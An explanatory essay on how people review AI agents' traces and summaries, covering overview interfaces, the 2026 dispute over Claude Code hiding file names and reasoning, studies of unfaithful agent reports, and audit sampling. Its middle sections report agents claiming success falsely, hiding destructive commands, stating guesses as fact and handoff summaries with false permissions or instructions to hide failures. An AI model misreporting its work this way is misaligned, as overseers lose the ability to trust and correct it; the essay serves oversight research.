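A fisheye view keeps everything on one screen by shrinking or dropping whatever the software thinks unimportant. George Furnas set out the idea in *Generalized Fisheye Views* (1986). Each item *x* gets a score that depends on the item *y* the reader is looking at:

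interest(*x*, *y*) = importance(*x*) − distance(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the reader of the aquarium run is looking at step 9, the result of 191, and the software shrinks every item that scores below zero. An item's score is its importance minus the number of steps between it and step 9. The software gives the adult price in step 2 an importance of 8, because a price on a web page looks like a finding, and the agent's decision in step 5 to use $30 an importance of 2, because it is one line of reasoning. Step 2 scores 8 − 7 = 1 and stays readable. Step 5 scores 2 − 4 = −2 and shrinks, although it is nearer to step 9 and is the line the reader needs.

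It would help to measure distance by which steps use each other's results. The 191 comes from the calculation in step 8, which uses the $30 from step 5, so step 5 is only two links away and scores 0, just enough to stay readable. In *Evaluating a Fisheye View of Source Code*, Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2006) similarly suggested giving more weight to code related in meaning to the code in focus. Their 16 participants worked faster with a fisheye view of a program than with an ordinary listing, though the advantage depended on the task.

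### The evidence for "overview first"

Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996) contains the best-known rule for interfaces with adjustable levels of detail, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He wrote it for displays of large data collections and based it on his own design projects. In *Beyond Guidelines* (2005), Craft and Cairns pointed out that other researchers often cited the rule as a justification but had done little to test it.

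The closest test of reading a long text is an experiment by Hornbæk and Frøkjær, analyzed in *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents* (2003). Twenty people wrote essays and answered questions about scientific documents, using three interfaces. One was an ordinary scrolling page, and another added a miniature of the whole document beside the text. The third was a fisheye view, in which an algorithm chose the important passages and shrank the rest until the reader clicked on them.

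Readers wrote better essays with the overview, and all but one preferred it. They finished reading sooner with the fisheye view but picked up less of what they had not been told to look for. They answered questions more slowly with the overview, even though they could use it to jump straight to a passage, because it also led them to explore parts of the document they didn't need.

That exploration could be worth a reviewer's time. Someone checking an agent's work often does not know what kind of mistake to look for, and may find one by reading more than the question requires.

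The fisheye readers said they did not trust the algorithm's choice of passages, yet they kept the shrunken passages open only briefly. Similarly, reviewers might believe a warning that a summary may be incomplete and still not open the steps.

The experiment is better evidence for overviews in general than for summaries written by a model. A miniature of a document includes every page, whereas a model that summarizes a trace selects what to leave out, as the fisheye algorithm did. A closer equivalent of the miniature would be a list of all groups in the run, with their lengths and failures, shown beside the summary. The experiment is also a limited guide to how people read agents' logs, because its twenty participants read well-organized scientific papers.

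A separate overview can be unnecessary when the levels of detail themselves help people find their way. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002), in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces with and without an Overview*, had 32 people find and compare places on two zoomable maps. Four in five preferred having a small overview map, but it made no difference to how many tasks they solved correctly. On one of the maps, people were faster without it. That map had several levels, with labels that helped people navigate, and switching between the overview and the main window took time.

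Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson (2008) reported similarly mixed findings in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, with no method best for every task. Separate panels take up space and require effort, zooming relies on memory, and distorted views make it harder to judge positions. Shneiderman's rule is a sensible starting point for a trace, but it doesn't specify what the overview must contain, which was the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

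### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code stopped naming the files it read. Users saw lines such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern" and had to open another view to see the names.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said on Hacker News that the display had to change because the agent could now work for much longer. At launch, about a year earlier, it could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window with little space and only one size of type. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release, and Cherny said that most users preferred it. He gave no figures, and people who build a tool may need fewer clues about what it is doing than people who don't. The developers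 who objected were also a self-selected group, so we can't tell from the thread how many users minded.

One chief technology officer explained that in a large codebase, files with "payment" in their names may belong to unrelated parts of the business. He wanted to see within the first three seconds which files the agent had chosen, before moving on to another session. Another developer had often used the file names to tell when to interrupt the agent and supply something it lacked. A count of files helps with neither task because it doesn't show which files the agent opened, and one commenter suggested that Anthropic might as well show a spinning icon.

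Cherny replied that the line gave people some understanding of what the model was doing, and that Anthropic might hide more as models improved. A count shows that the agent is busy. Better models make fewer wrong turns, but those wrong turns are no easier to spot, and one in a day-long run can waste far more work than one in a 30-second run.

The technology officer also argued, on security grounds, that people should be able to see where agents get their information, especially as reports of agents misbehaving become more common. If an agent opens a file of passwords, the file's name on the screen would alert someone watching, though probably too late to prevent the read. A rule that blocks access protects better, and the example configuration in Anthropic's settings documentation has such rules for files that hold secrets. File names are more useful afterwards, to someone working out what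 the agent had access to.

Anthropic restored part of the information in a February 17 update, which, according to its changelog, displayed the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. This helps someone watching the first few seconds, if the name stays on screen long enough to read, but not someone who returns after the search has finished. On February 18, Sawers (2026) reported in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that an open-source tool for observing the agent's file access had appeared.

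### A verbose mode with a new meaning

Anthropic responded to the complaints mainly by changing verbose mode, an existing setting for people who wanted more output. In January, *Verbose mode* (cboone, 2026) had recommended the setting because it showed everything the model was "thinking through", which made it easier to notice when a session was going astray. The revised verbose mode restored the file names, and a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O, opened the reasoning and the output of sub-agents.

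This created the intermediate level people had asked for, but under a name they associated with too much text. Several rejected it without realizing it had changed. Cherny agreed that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it".

One user also found it hard to keep track of their place when switching modes to look at a single result. Another pressed Ctrl+O and saw details for only the last four messages, and needed a second shortcut to see the rest. Cherny attributed this limit to slow terminals and promised to show the last 10 to 20 messages. Other developers doubted his explanation because programs have displayed long files one screen at a time for decades.

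The change had the worst consequences for a blind developer in the same thread. A sighted user can skip unwanted text, but a screen reader reads it aloud line by line. The old display, which showed file names in the main text, had been a usable middle level. The new one offered either "no information" or, in verbose mode as the developer then knew it, "all information". Cherny pointed to the revised verbose mode. Claude Code has since added a screen reader setting that removes decorative borders and animations, although its description doesn't mention file names.

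### Hiding the reasoning

Users also objected to Anthropic's separate decision to hide the reasoning summaries, which most people did not look at. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reported that developers at workshops in London noticed that the summaries were gone.

Some of the users who did look at the reasoning had specific uses for it. In the discussion that followed, one user said they read it mainly after a failure, to work out how to word the next attempt. Another often learned from it that their own instructions had left something out. A third had written software that interrupted the agent when its reasoning contained words such as "pragmatic", which in that user's experience came before a poor fix. A count of how often people open the reasoning would miss this last use, because only the software reads the text. However, one commenter had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then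 do the right thing, so stopping the agent at the first odd sentence will sometimes interrupt good work.

Cherny called the change "UI-only", meaning that it affected the display but not the model's reasoning. But he added that session files saved with the setting on would not contain the reasoning either. He was answering a user who had analyzed old session files and concluded that Claude was reasoning less than before, and he warned that the missing text could mislead such an analysis. The user replied that their files went back to before the reasoning disappeared, and that people without old copies had only their memories to rely on.

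Complaints about quality during those months had real causes, though not necessarily the one this user suspected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) summarized Anthropic's investigation, which found three faults in the software around the model. One, introduced on March 26, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. Visible summaries might not have exposed that fault, but a change meant to tidy the screen had removed evidence just when users were trying to diagnose a problem.

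### The settings since then

By late 2026, Claude Code had more ways to change the level of detail, but it still opened with the condensed display. The table combines Anthropic's June settings page with later documentation.

| Part of the display | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Shortened | Verbose setting for full output |
| Reasoning summary | Closed stub in the terminal | A setting that shows it |
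| Whole session | Standard view | Verbose view, or a shorter "focus" view |
| Note about something the user may have missed | Off | An optional side agent |

The June page describes verbose mode as showing "full tool output" and doesn't mention a level that adds only file names. The focus view, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in April, instead shows only the last request, a one-line summary of tool use with the size of the edits, and the final response.

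The optional side agent can bring a detail to readers' attention without their having to drill down. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, it rereads the conversation from time to time, looks for one thing the user might have missed, such as a tradeoff the main agent made without mentioning it, and puts a short note above the input box. A note about an estimated ticket price would reach someone who had no reason to open the steps. The side agent uses the same model as the session and cannot open files, so it may share the main agent's blind spots.

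Since the fall, Anthropic has also invited users to build their own display by writing small programs that add to the interface or replace parts of it (*Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript*). That suits a developer who misses the file names, but not a new user who never knew the display once included them.

### What should stay visible at every level

The dispute suggests testing each line in the opening view by whether it would read differently if the agent had gone wrong. "Read 3 files" fails because it would read the same whichever three files the agent opened. "Read refunds.py, ledger.py and 1 other in payments" is a few words longer, but it would show a user who had asked about onboarding that the agent may be looking in the wrong place.

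When an agent reads 200 files, listing every name takes up too much room. Software can shorten the list without reducing it to a number by naming the folders and listing separately any file outside the project or in a folder the user has marked as sensitive. The result still fits on one line: "Read 198 files in payments and 2 in private-keys."

Unknowns, assumptions, contradicted requirements and irreversible actions belong in the top-level summary. Reasoning text and full tool results can stay closed for most readers if the line above them shows whether they contain anything unusual.

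A missing check also belongs on this list. Until November 2026, the main view in Claude Code showed nothing when the automated safety check returned no result for a sub-agent's action. According to the changelog, it now shows a notice.

### A default for each review job

A single opening view can't suit people who are doing different jobs. The choices below follow from what each reviewer has to decide.

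| Review job | Open on arrival | One action away |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a run start | The request, and the names of files or pages as the agent opens them | Search results and reasoning |
| Approving an action | The exact command or form, in full | The steps that led to it |
| Accepting finished work | Requirements, assumptions and unknowns | The steps behind each line |
| Finding the cause of a fault | The record where the wrong value first appears | Neighboring steps, and a search of the whole run |
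| Auditing many runs | A status and labels for each run | The full trace of any run |

Approval is the one job for which a summary should never replace the original. Claude Code has a list of recently blocked actions that users can approve. Since October 30, 2026, it has not let users approve any action they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. Other tools could easily copy this rule.

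For an investigation, the interface should open on the record and provide a search box. The agent platform Dreadnode starts in a compact view and advises users to switch to the expanded one when something has gone wrong. Its search covers the whole session, including messages that have not yet loaded on the screen. Someone looking for the $30 could type the figure and go straight to step 5 without relying on a summary.

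Software can often tell which job a reviewer is doing. Someone responding to a permission prompt is deciding whether to approve an action, and someone who opens a run from an error report is probably looking for a cause. Claude Code makes one such inference when it shows a one-line recap to users who return to the terminal after a few minutes away. The device is a less reliable clue, because someone using a phone may be away from their desk and still need to approve something important. In August, Anthropic's *Changelog* noted that people following a session remotely could watch some sub-agents' tool calls live, but saw only the status of sub-agents running in the background, as they do by default.

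### Keeping the reader's place

A reviewer who loses their place may not bother to open the next item. How easily that happens depends largely on whether a control opens one item or changes the whole screen. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares what Ctrl+O did in two tools. In Claude Code it switched to a separate transcript screen, while in Qwen Code it changed how much of each tool result appeared within the same conversation.

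Opening a single item changes the page least. In the version of Claude Code that responds to the mouse, clicking a shortened result expands it in place, along with the tool call that produced it, so the reader can see which command produced which output. Another click closes it. Only items with more to show respond to a click, so readers don't open one and find nothing new.

When a reader clicks a line, it should stay at the same height on the screen while the new text opens below it. If the detail needs a separate panel or page, the interface should highlight the matching line in the overview, and the back button should return the reader to that line. Permanent step numbers also help, because a reader can write down "step 5" and find it again in any view.

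During a live run, new output can move the page while someone is reading. Claude Code follows the newest output by default. Users can turn this off, but permission prompts will still scroll into view. A better default might be to stop following when the reader opens an older step and show a count of new steps instead. All of these controls also have to work from a keyboard and announce whether an item is open, so that screen reader users can hear one result without the whole log.

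### Detail that almost nobody opens

If most people don't look at an agent's reasoning, that is a good reason to close it by default but a weak reason to remove it. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 20 contain a serious fault. Users open the reasoning in ten runs, and eight of those ten are faulty. They opened it in 1% of all runs, but in 40% of the faulty runs and 0.2% of the others. Removing the reasoning because of the 1% would take it away from people who were using it to investigate. Anthropic has not published figures that separate faulty runs from the others.

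People don't open detail they can't find or have no reason to suspect, so a low opening rate can also come from the design and doesn't mean the detail is useless.

Closing, however, is often right. Showing a detail to everyone saves time overall if

*q* × *B* > *c*

where *q* is the share of runs in which seeing it helps, *B* is the time it then saves, and *c* is the time it takes to read or skip in every run. Suppose a detail helps in one run in a hundred and then saves an hour of work. It is worth 36 seconds per run. File names that take two seconds to glance at should therefore be visible, while a page of reasoning that takes a minute to skim should be closed. If reviewers open the closed reasoning in only half of the runs where it would help, it is still worth 18 seconds per run, minus the time they spend reading it.

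Closed detail takes almost none of the reader's time, but it may take extra work to produce. A saved tool result needs only storage, whereas a reasoning summary needs another model call and can delay the response. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision, and it is strongest when a developer is waiting for the response. It is much weaker for an overnight run, when nobody is watching or would notice the delay. Because the reasoning is encrypted, the user can't go back and read the original after a fault appears. A sensible default would request and store summaries for long unattended runs, but keep them closed.

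Stored detail must also last until someone needs it. Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. If someone finds a fault in the sixth week, the reviewer may have only a summary.

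## Checking a model-written summary against the trace

A reviewer who reads only the summary depends on it to represent the trace. In published tests, human raters have judged as many as 98% of summaries complete enough and as few as 48% faithful. The tests differ in which model wrote the summary, what it was for, and how strict the raters were.

### Four ways a summary can be wrong

The table gives an invented example of each fault for the aquarium run, in which the agent found no youth ticket price and used $30.

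| Fault | Sentence in the summary | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "The website lists a youth price of $30." | Two pages without a youth price |
| Omission | "Day tickets for four visits cost $440." | A guess that makes up part of the $440 |
| Softened wording | "The youth price is approximate." | No youth price at all, only a guess |
| Wrong reason for a real action | "I used $30 because children get a quarter off." | The $30, but no mention of a discount |

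A reader can check for invented content, softened wording and wrong reasons by comparing each sentence of the summary with the trace, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder omissions are to notice than contradictions or inventions. Each of 800 online workers read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture with a short text, and answered whether the explanation contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and the others had a planted omission, contradiction or invention. The workers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invention and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the 39% probably came from workers who hadn't noticed the omission.

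Six AI models had the same weakness. They caught 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions.

Moral explanations differ from agent summaries, and some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to mention. But these readers could see the picture and text, while someone who reads only the top level of a trace has less to check the summary against.

Participants also reported errors more often in explanations with hedged wording (50%) than in those with confident wording (41%). A summary that drops "estimated" may therefore make readers less likely to look for errors, as well as leaving out a fact.

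### When the agent describes its own work

An agent may still have its reasoning available when it writes its self-report, so it can include reasons that are missing from the action log. But the same model did the work and describes it, so if it misread a page, its report will probably repeat the misreading.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the conversations and tool records that preceded them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The reports came from logs of public projects that developers had agreed to publish, so the rate could be different inside companies.

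The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the pull request used a different branch. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to the previous version. A third filtered a code checker's output down to one line and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

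An agent can also report a guess as fact. In one session, the agent requested an assessment, which suggested that one part of an audio program might not be receiving sound. The agent then wrote in its final report that this part "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing in the records had isolated it as the cause.

Recent models still make false reports. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

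Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared final messages with command logs for 14 combinations of model and agent software. Each combination did six small coding jobs three times. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code did in 2, while most combinations never did. With so few runs, the ranking of products is uncertain, but the method needs little more than a log and a final message.

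A report can be false without any intent to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between the report and the trace, which a reviewer can check without knowing the agent's intent.

### Reasons given afterwards

Even raw reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, and final answers tend to leave out more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 answers that followed a hint. Software searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" when the hint was a professor's opinion.

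| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The share with the words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A word search misses paraphrases, and a long reasoning text is more likely than a short answer to contain a word like "source" by accident. Still, the gap is large enough that a reviewer should prefer a summary based on the raw reasoning, where available, to one based on the agent's final message.

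Asking the agent to explain itself may not close the gap. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with a method they call Thought Injection. They asked three open models for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

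Without an injection, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists. After an injection, it appeared in 26–44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, depending on the kind of reason inserted, and in less than 15% of the two Qwen models' lists. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
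|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models often gave an unrelated explanation instead, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields. The study included 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every injected answer, so it seems to include answers where the injection failed. Leaving those out could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to as much as 63% for plausible reasons, but only to about 7% for extreme ones.

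An agent's reasoning rarely contains a sentence inserted by someone else, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary work. The experiment's advantage is that the researchers knew the real cause, which a reviewer who asks an agent why it used $30 does not. For that reviewer, a sensible answer is weak evidence that the stated reason is true.

### Summaries the agent writes for itself

When a run becomes too long for the model to take in, many agents write a summary of the work so far, drop most of the earlier history and continue from the summary. People may never read these summaries, but a mistake in one can affect the rest of the run. In a failed run described in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the summary included "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", although the transactions the agent had seen contained a different amount. The agent then used the wrong figure in its final sum.

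In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for false permissions and false restrictions in handoff summaries written by two small open models. In a follow-up round on new versions of the tasks, at least 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained a false permission, and at least 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively, contained a false restriction. In one run, a man approved a name change and then withdrew his approval, but the summary still included the approval. When restarted from that summary, the agent made the change in two of four attempts. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not make the change in any attempt.

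Chu also cites OpenAI's figures from training two models. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of the other's for containing instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI reported that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

A source link that ends at a handoff summary proves little. The software should keep the history that the agent dropped, so that the link can lead to the original page or transaction.

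### Pull-request descriptions

An agent's pull-request description reports its own work to a reader who may not have seen any of it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents on how well their descriptions matched the code. The score compares the description's length with the amount of changed code, the file types it mentions with the types that changed, and its wording with the kind of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly did not match the code.

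The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly mismatched. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that were not in the code, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or incomplete text.

Project maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80% of the others. The lower rate doesn't prove that maintainers noticed the mismatches. More than half of the 406 mismatched pull requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. The researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which suggests that some of these pull requests may have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway.

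The two studies measured different things, so the 1.7% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a fault. Gong and colleagues' score missed 45% of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, and it can't detect a description of a fix that doesn't work. Yang and colleagues read each claim against the whole record and counted a report as faulty if it contained even one bad claim.

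Other automatic comparisons have the same limit. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions closely resemble their code changes, slightly more so than people's descriptions do. But a description can use the right terms and still be wrong about whether the bug is fixed. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single commits (saved batches of edits) but worse at summarizing a whole pull request. In an interface with several levels of detail, the level people read most may also be the least reliable.

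### When a second model writes the summary

A second model is less biased toward the agent's account of events, but it receives only what the software passes to it, which usually includes that account. If it is the same model as the agent, it may also make the same mistakes.

The best results come from Anthropic's monitoring of computer use. Sumers and colleagues report that staff compared summaries with the original interactions and rated them on a four-point scale. Staff rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy, and 98% for completeness. A "Mostly" rating allowed minor faults, and Anthropic considered such summaries accurate enough to judge harm. A wrong ticket price is a minor fault when a reviewer is looking for fraud, but it matters to someone buying the ticket. The summaries also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

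*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, less reassuring test. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, explained how agents had answered research questions. Human evaluators judged 48% of 23 summaries faithful when the model summarized the trace directly, compared with all 32 when it worked from a report with source links.

To build that report, the model first divides the task into requirements. For each step, it proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence there was, with pointers to the trace. Software then rejects pointers to missing or unsuitable text. When the model filled in the same form in one go, without these checks, 87% of the summaries were faithful but only 48% were complete, compared with 94% under the full procedure. The sample covered only 12 questions, and the researchers were testing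 their own method.

Even this report could fail to flag the aquarium guess. It distinguishes between outside evidence and evidence the agent supplied, but accepts both. Because $30 appears in the agent's reasoning, the youth price would probably be labeled "Self Grounded", which does not count as a mismatch. An interface for reviewers should display that label as a warning.

A team can also use a second model to check a summary. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether models could tell real successes from false ones by reading transcripts of customer-service agents. A database showed which requests the agents had completed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.65. Phrases such as "successfully updated" made the models more likely to rate the work as complete, whether or not it was. Removing the agent's closing message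 did not raise any model's score above 0.65. The judging models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old.

False success accounted for 3% of failures in phone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that an independent check during the work may help more than a judge afterwards.

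When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, it found 60% of them. When they had it compare the claims with the records using a procedure based on common faults, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But it checked only the claims in the report, so a report with no claims would have passed.

Omissions are harder for model judges to catch than unfaithful statements. In the test by Vineis and colleagues, a judge with access to the source-linked report caught 14 of 16 unfaithful summaries, but a judge caught only 9 of the 25 summaries that people found incomplete. More specific instructions can help. In Park and colleagues' study, a judge found 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations in both cases.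 With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

### The check in both directions

A complete check goes from the summary to the trace and then back again:

1. Divide the summary into separate claims and open the source link for each. Check that the source concerns the same item and version as the claim, and that the claim is no more certain than the source.
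2. List the consequential entries in the trace, whether or not the summary mentions them. These include changes to files, payments, messages, deletions, failed searches and commands, estimates, and every number used in the answer.
3. For each entry, look for the sentence in the summary that covers it. If there is none, decide whether knowing about the entry could change the reviewer's decision.
4. Correct the summary, then check the new sentences in the same way.

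The aquarium summary with citations had four claims. Day tickets cost $440 (step 8), a family membership costs $249 (step 7), the family saves $191 (step 9), and adult tickets cost $40 each (step 2). The sum in step 8 includes $440 of tickets and the other three sources match their claims, so the summary passes the first part of the check.

The second part starts from the trace:

| Entry in the trace | Covered by the summary? |
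|---|---|
| Steps 3 and 4: no youth price on two pages | No |
| Step 5: $30 used as an estimate | No |
| Step 7: family membership costs $249 | Yes |
| Step 8: calculation uses 40, 30 and 249 | The 30 appears only inside the $440 |

The summary needs another sentence: "The $440 includes an estimated $30 per visit for the five-year-old, because neither page had a youth price (steps 3–5)."

Checking claims cannot reliably find omissions because every check starts from a sentence in the summary. If the summary had only the sentence about adult tickets, it would pass. A careful reader who traced the $440 back to its inputs might find the guess, since the guess is part of that claim. But if the agent had also deleted a file, none of the four claims would lead the reader to the deletion.

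Searching the trace for actions the summary omits takes more work than checking the summary's claims, because a typical coding session has far more actions than its summary has claims. Software can shorten the list of actions by leaving out routine steps, but a rule that leaves out too much creates new omissions.

Neither part of the check would catch the agent's unexplained decision to count the two-year-old as free. To find gaps like that, someone also has to compare the summary with the user's request, using the checklist of requirements.

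### Facts that software can fill in

Some lines of a summary do not need a model. Software can write them from the record and keep the model from changing them.

| Fact | How software obtains it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | Compares all files before and after the run | Whether the changes do what the user wanted |
| Failed commands | Reads the code that each program returns when it ends | Whether the agent later fixed the problem |
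| Tests run | Saves the command, the result and the version of the code | What the tests cover |
| Work delivered, money paid, messages sent | Saves the destination and the receiving service's confirmation | Whether the user wanted that destination |

Comparing the files themselves is safer than listing the agent's edit commands, because a script can change files too. Recording versions and destinations would have exposed several of the false reports described above. Software could have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol's final file had never run, that the healthy server was running the old version, and that the finished work had gone to the wrong branch.

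Software can also search for the source of each number in a calculation. In the aquarium run, the 40 comes from step 2, the 249 comes from step 7, and the two adults and four visits come from the request. The 30 doesn't appear in the request or in any page. This search works even when the provider hides the raw reasoning and step 5 is missing from the record. It will sometimes find a false match, such as the 30 in an opening time of 9:30, so the interface should show each matching passage.

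An accurate record that tests ran or passed can still mislead a reader who takes it as proof that the work is correct. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps that the author could check, so the line "tests run" would have been the same for good and bad work. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that when an agent's own last test passed, the work passed the researchers' hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Passing the project's full test suite doesn't guarantee correct work either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 184 faulty submissions in which the last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success, and in 93 of them that run was the project's own suite. A line such as "42 tests passed; none covers refunds" is more useful than "all tests passed", but someone has to work out what the tests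 cover.

### When a summary is enough

Whether a reviewer can rely on a summary depends on the decision being made, who or what wrote the summary, and how it was checked. These recommendations follow from the evidence, but no study has tested them as a set.

| Decision | Summary to start from | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of many runs to open | Labels by a second model | People compare some labels with full traces, including runs that the model did not flag |
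| Accepting work that is easy to undo | The agent's self-report, beside facts from software | Software looks for changes and failures that the report omits |
| Accepting a result that others will act on | A second model's summary with source links | Both directions, and a person opens the source of every decisive claim |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Either author's summary, as an index | The original record must support the conclusion |
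| Approving an action | None | The reviewer reads the exact action |

A reviewer can use the log to confirm what an agent did, but not why. Explanations of an agent's reasons therefore need more caution than descriptions of its actions, whichever model writes them. If the reason matters, for example because the reviewer suspects that the agent ignored an instruction, the reviewer should treat the explanation as a lead to investigate.

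A summary can also be good enough for one decision but not for another. Once the sentence about the estimate was added, the family could use the aquarium summary to decide whether to buy the membership, because the choice would be the same whatever the youth price was. They could not rely on the $191 figure until someone found that price.

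## Deciding how much to open

A reviewer with many runs has time to check only a few summaries against their traces in both directions. For the benchmark *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) paid people with experience in software debugging to mark every error in agents' traces. Each trace took them 30 to 40 minutes. At that speed, 200 runs would take about 117 hours. The reviewer therefore has to choose what to open, and then infer what they can about the rest from the opened parts.

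### How auditors choose

Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices and payments. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, they can examine everything, pick out specific items, take a sample, or combine these methods. Examining everything suits a small number of large items, or a test that software can run on every item. Auditors may pick out items that are suspicious, unusual or especially risky, or that have a history of errors. In a sample, every item must have a chance of selection under both PCAOB's *AS 2315* and the international standard ISA 530, whose British version is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025).

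Under AS 2315, auditors examine every item that is too risky to leave to sampling, such as an entry so large that an error in it would matter on its own. They can then sample from the rest.

Neither fixed rules nor random selection is enough alone for choosing which runs to open. Suppose a reviewer of 200 shopping runs opens every run with a failed command and every purchase over $500. If the agent also guesses missing prices, neither rule checks for that, and the reviewer will find a guess only by accident. Random selection can turn up a fault that nobody thought of, but it is likely to miss a rare one. If the agent deleted a customer's files in one of the 200 runs, a reviewer who opens 20 at random has only a 10% chance of opening that run.

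Reviewers can estimate the overall fault rate from randomly chosen runs, but not from runs chosen because they looked suspicious. If 3 of 24 randomly chosen runs are faulty, 12.5% is a fair estimate for the group they came from. A reviewer who finds faults in 8 of 26 suspicious runs cannot infer that 31% of all the runs are faulty.

The source of the sample also matters. AS 2315 points out that auditors cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, so they need another source, such as shipping documents. For the same reason, a reviewer looking for omissions has to sample entries from the action log, not statements from the summaries.

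Sometimes the record for a selected run is missing. Under ISA 530, an auditor who cannot test an item in any suitable way must count it as an error. A reviewer who replaces an unreadable run with a readable one may leave out the runs that went wrong.

### The number of runs to open

Let *p* be the share of summaries that are faulty. A randomly chosen summary is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independently chosen summaries are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of meeting at least one faulty summary is therefore

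*C* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Solving for *n* gives the number to open for a wanted confidence *C*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault when 5% of summaries are faulty, a reviewer needs to check ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, or 59 summaries. AS 2315 has an almost identical example, in which an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the error rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low.

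The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. If the reviewer notices only half of them, *p* has to be halved, because only half of the faulty summaries will register as faulty.

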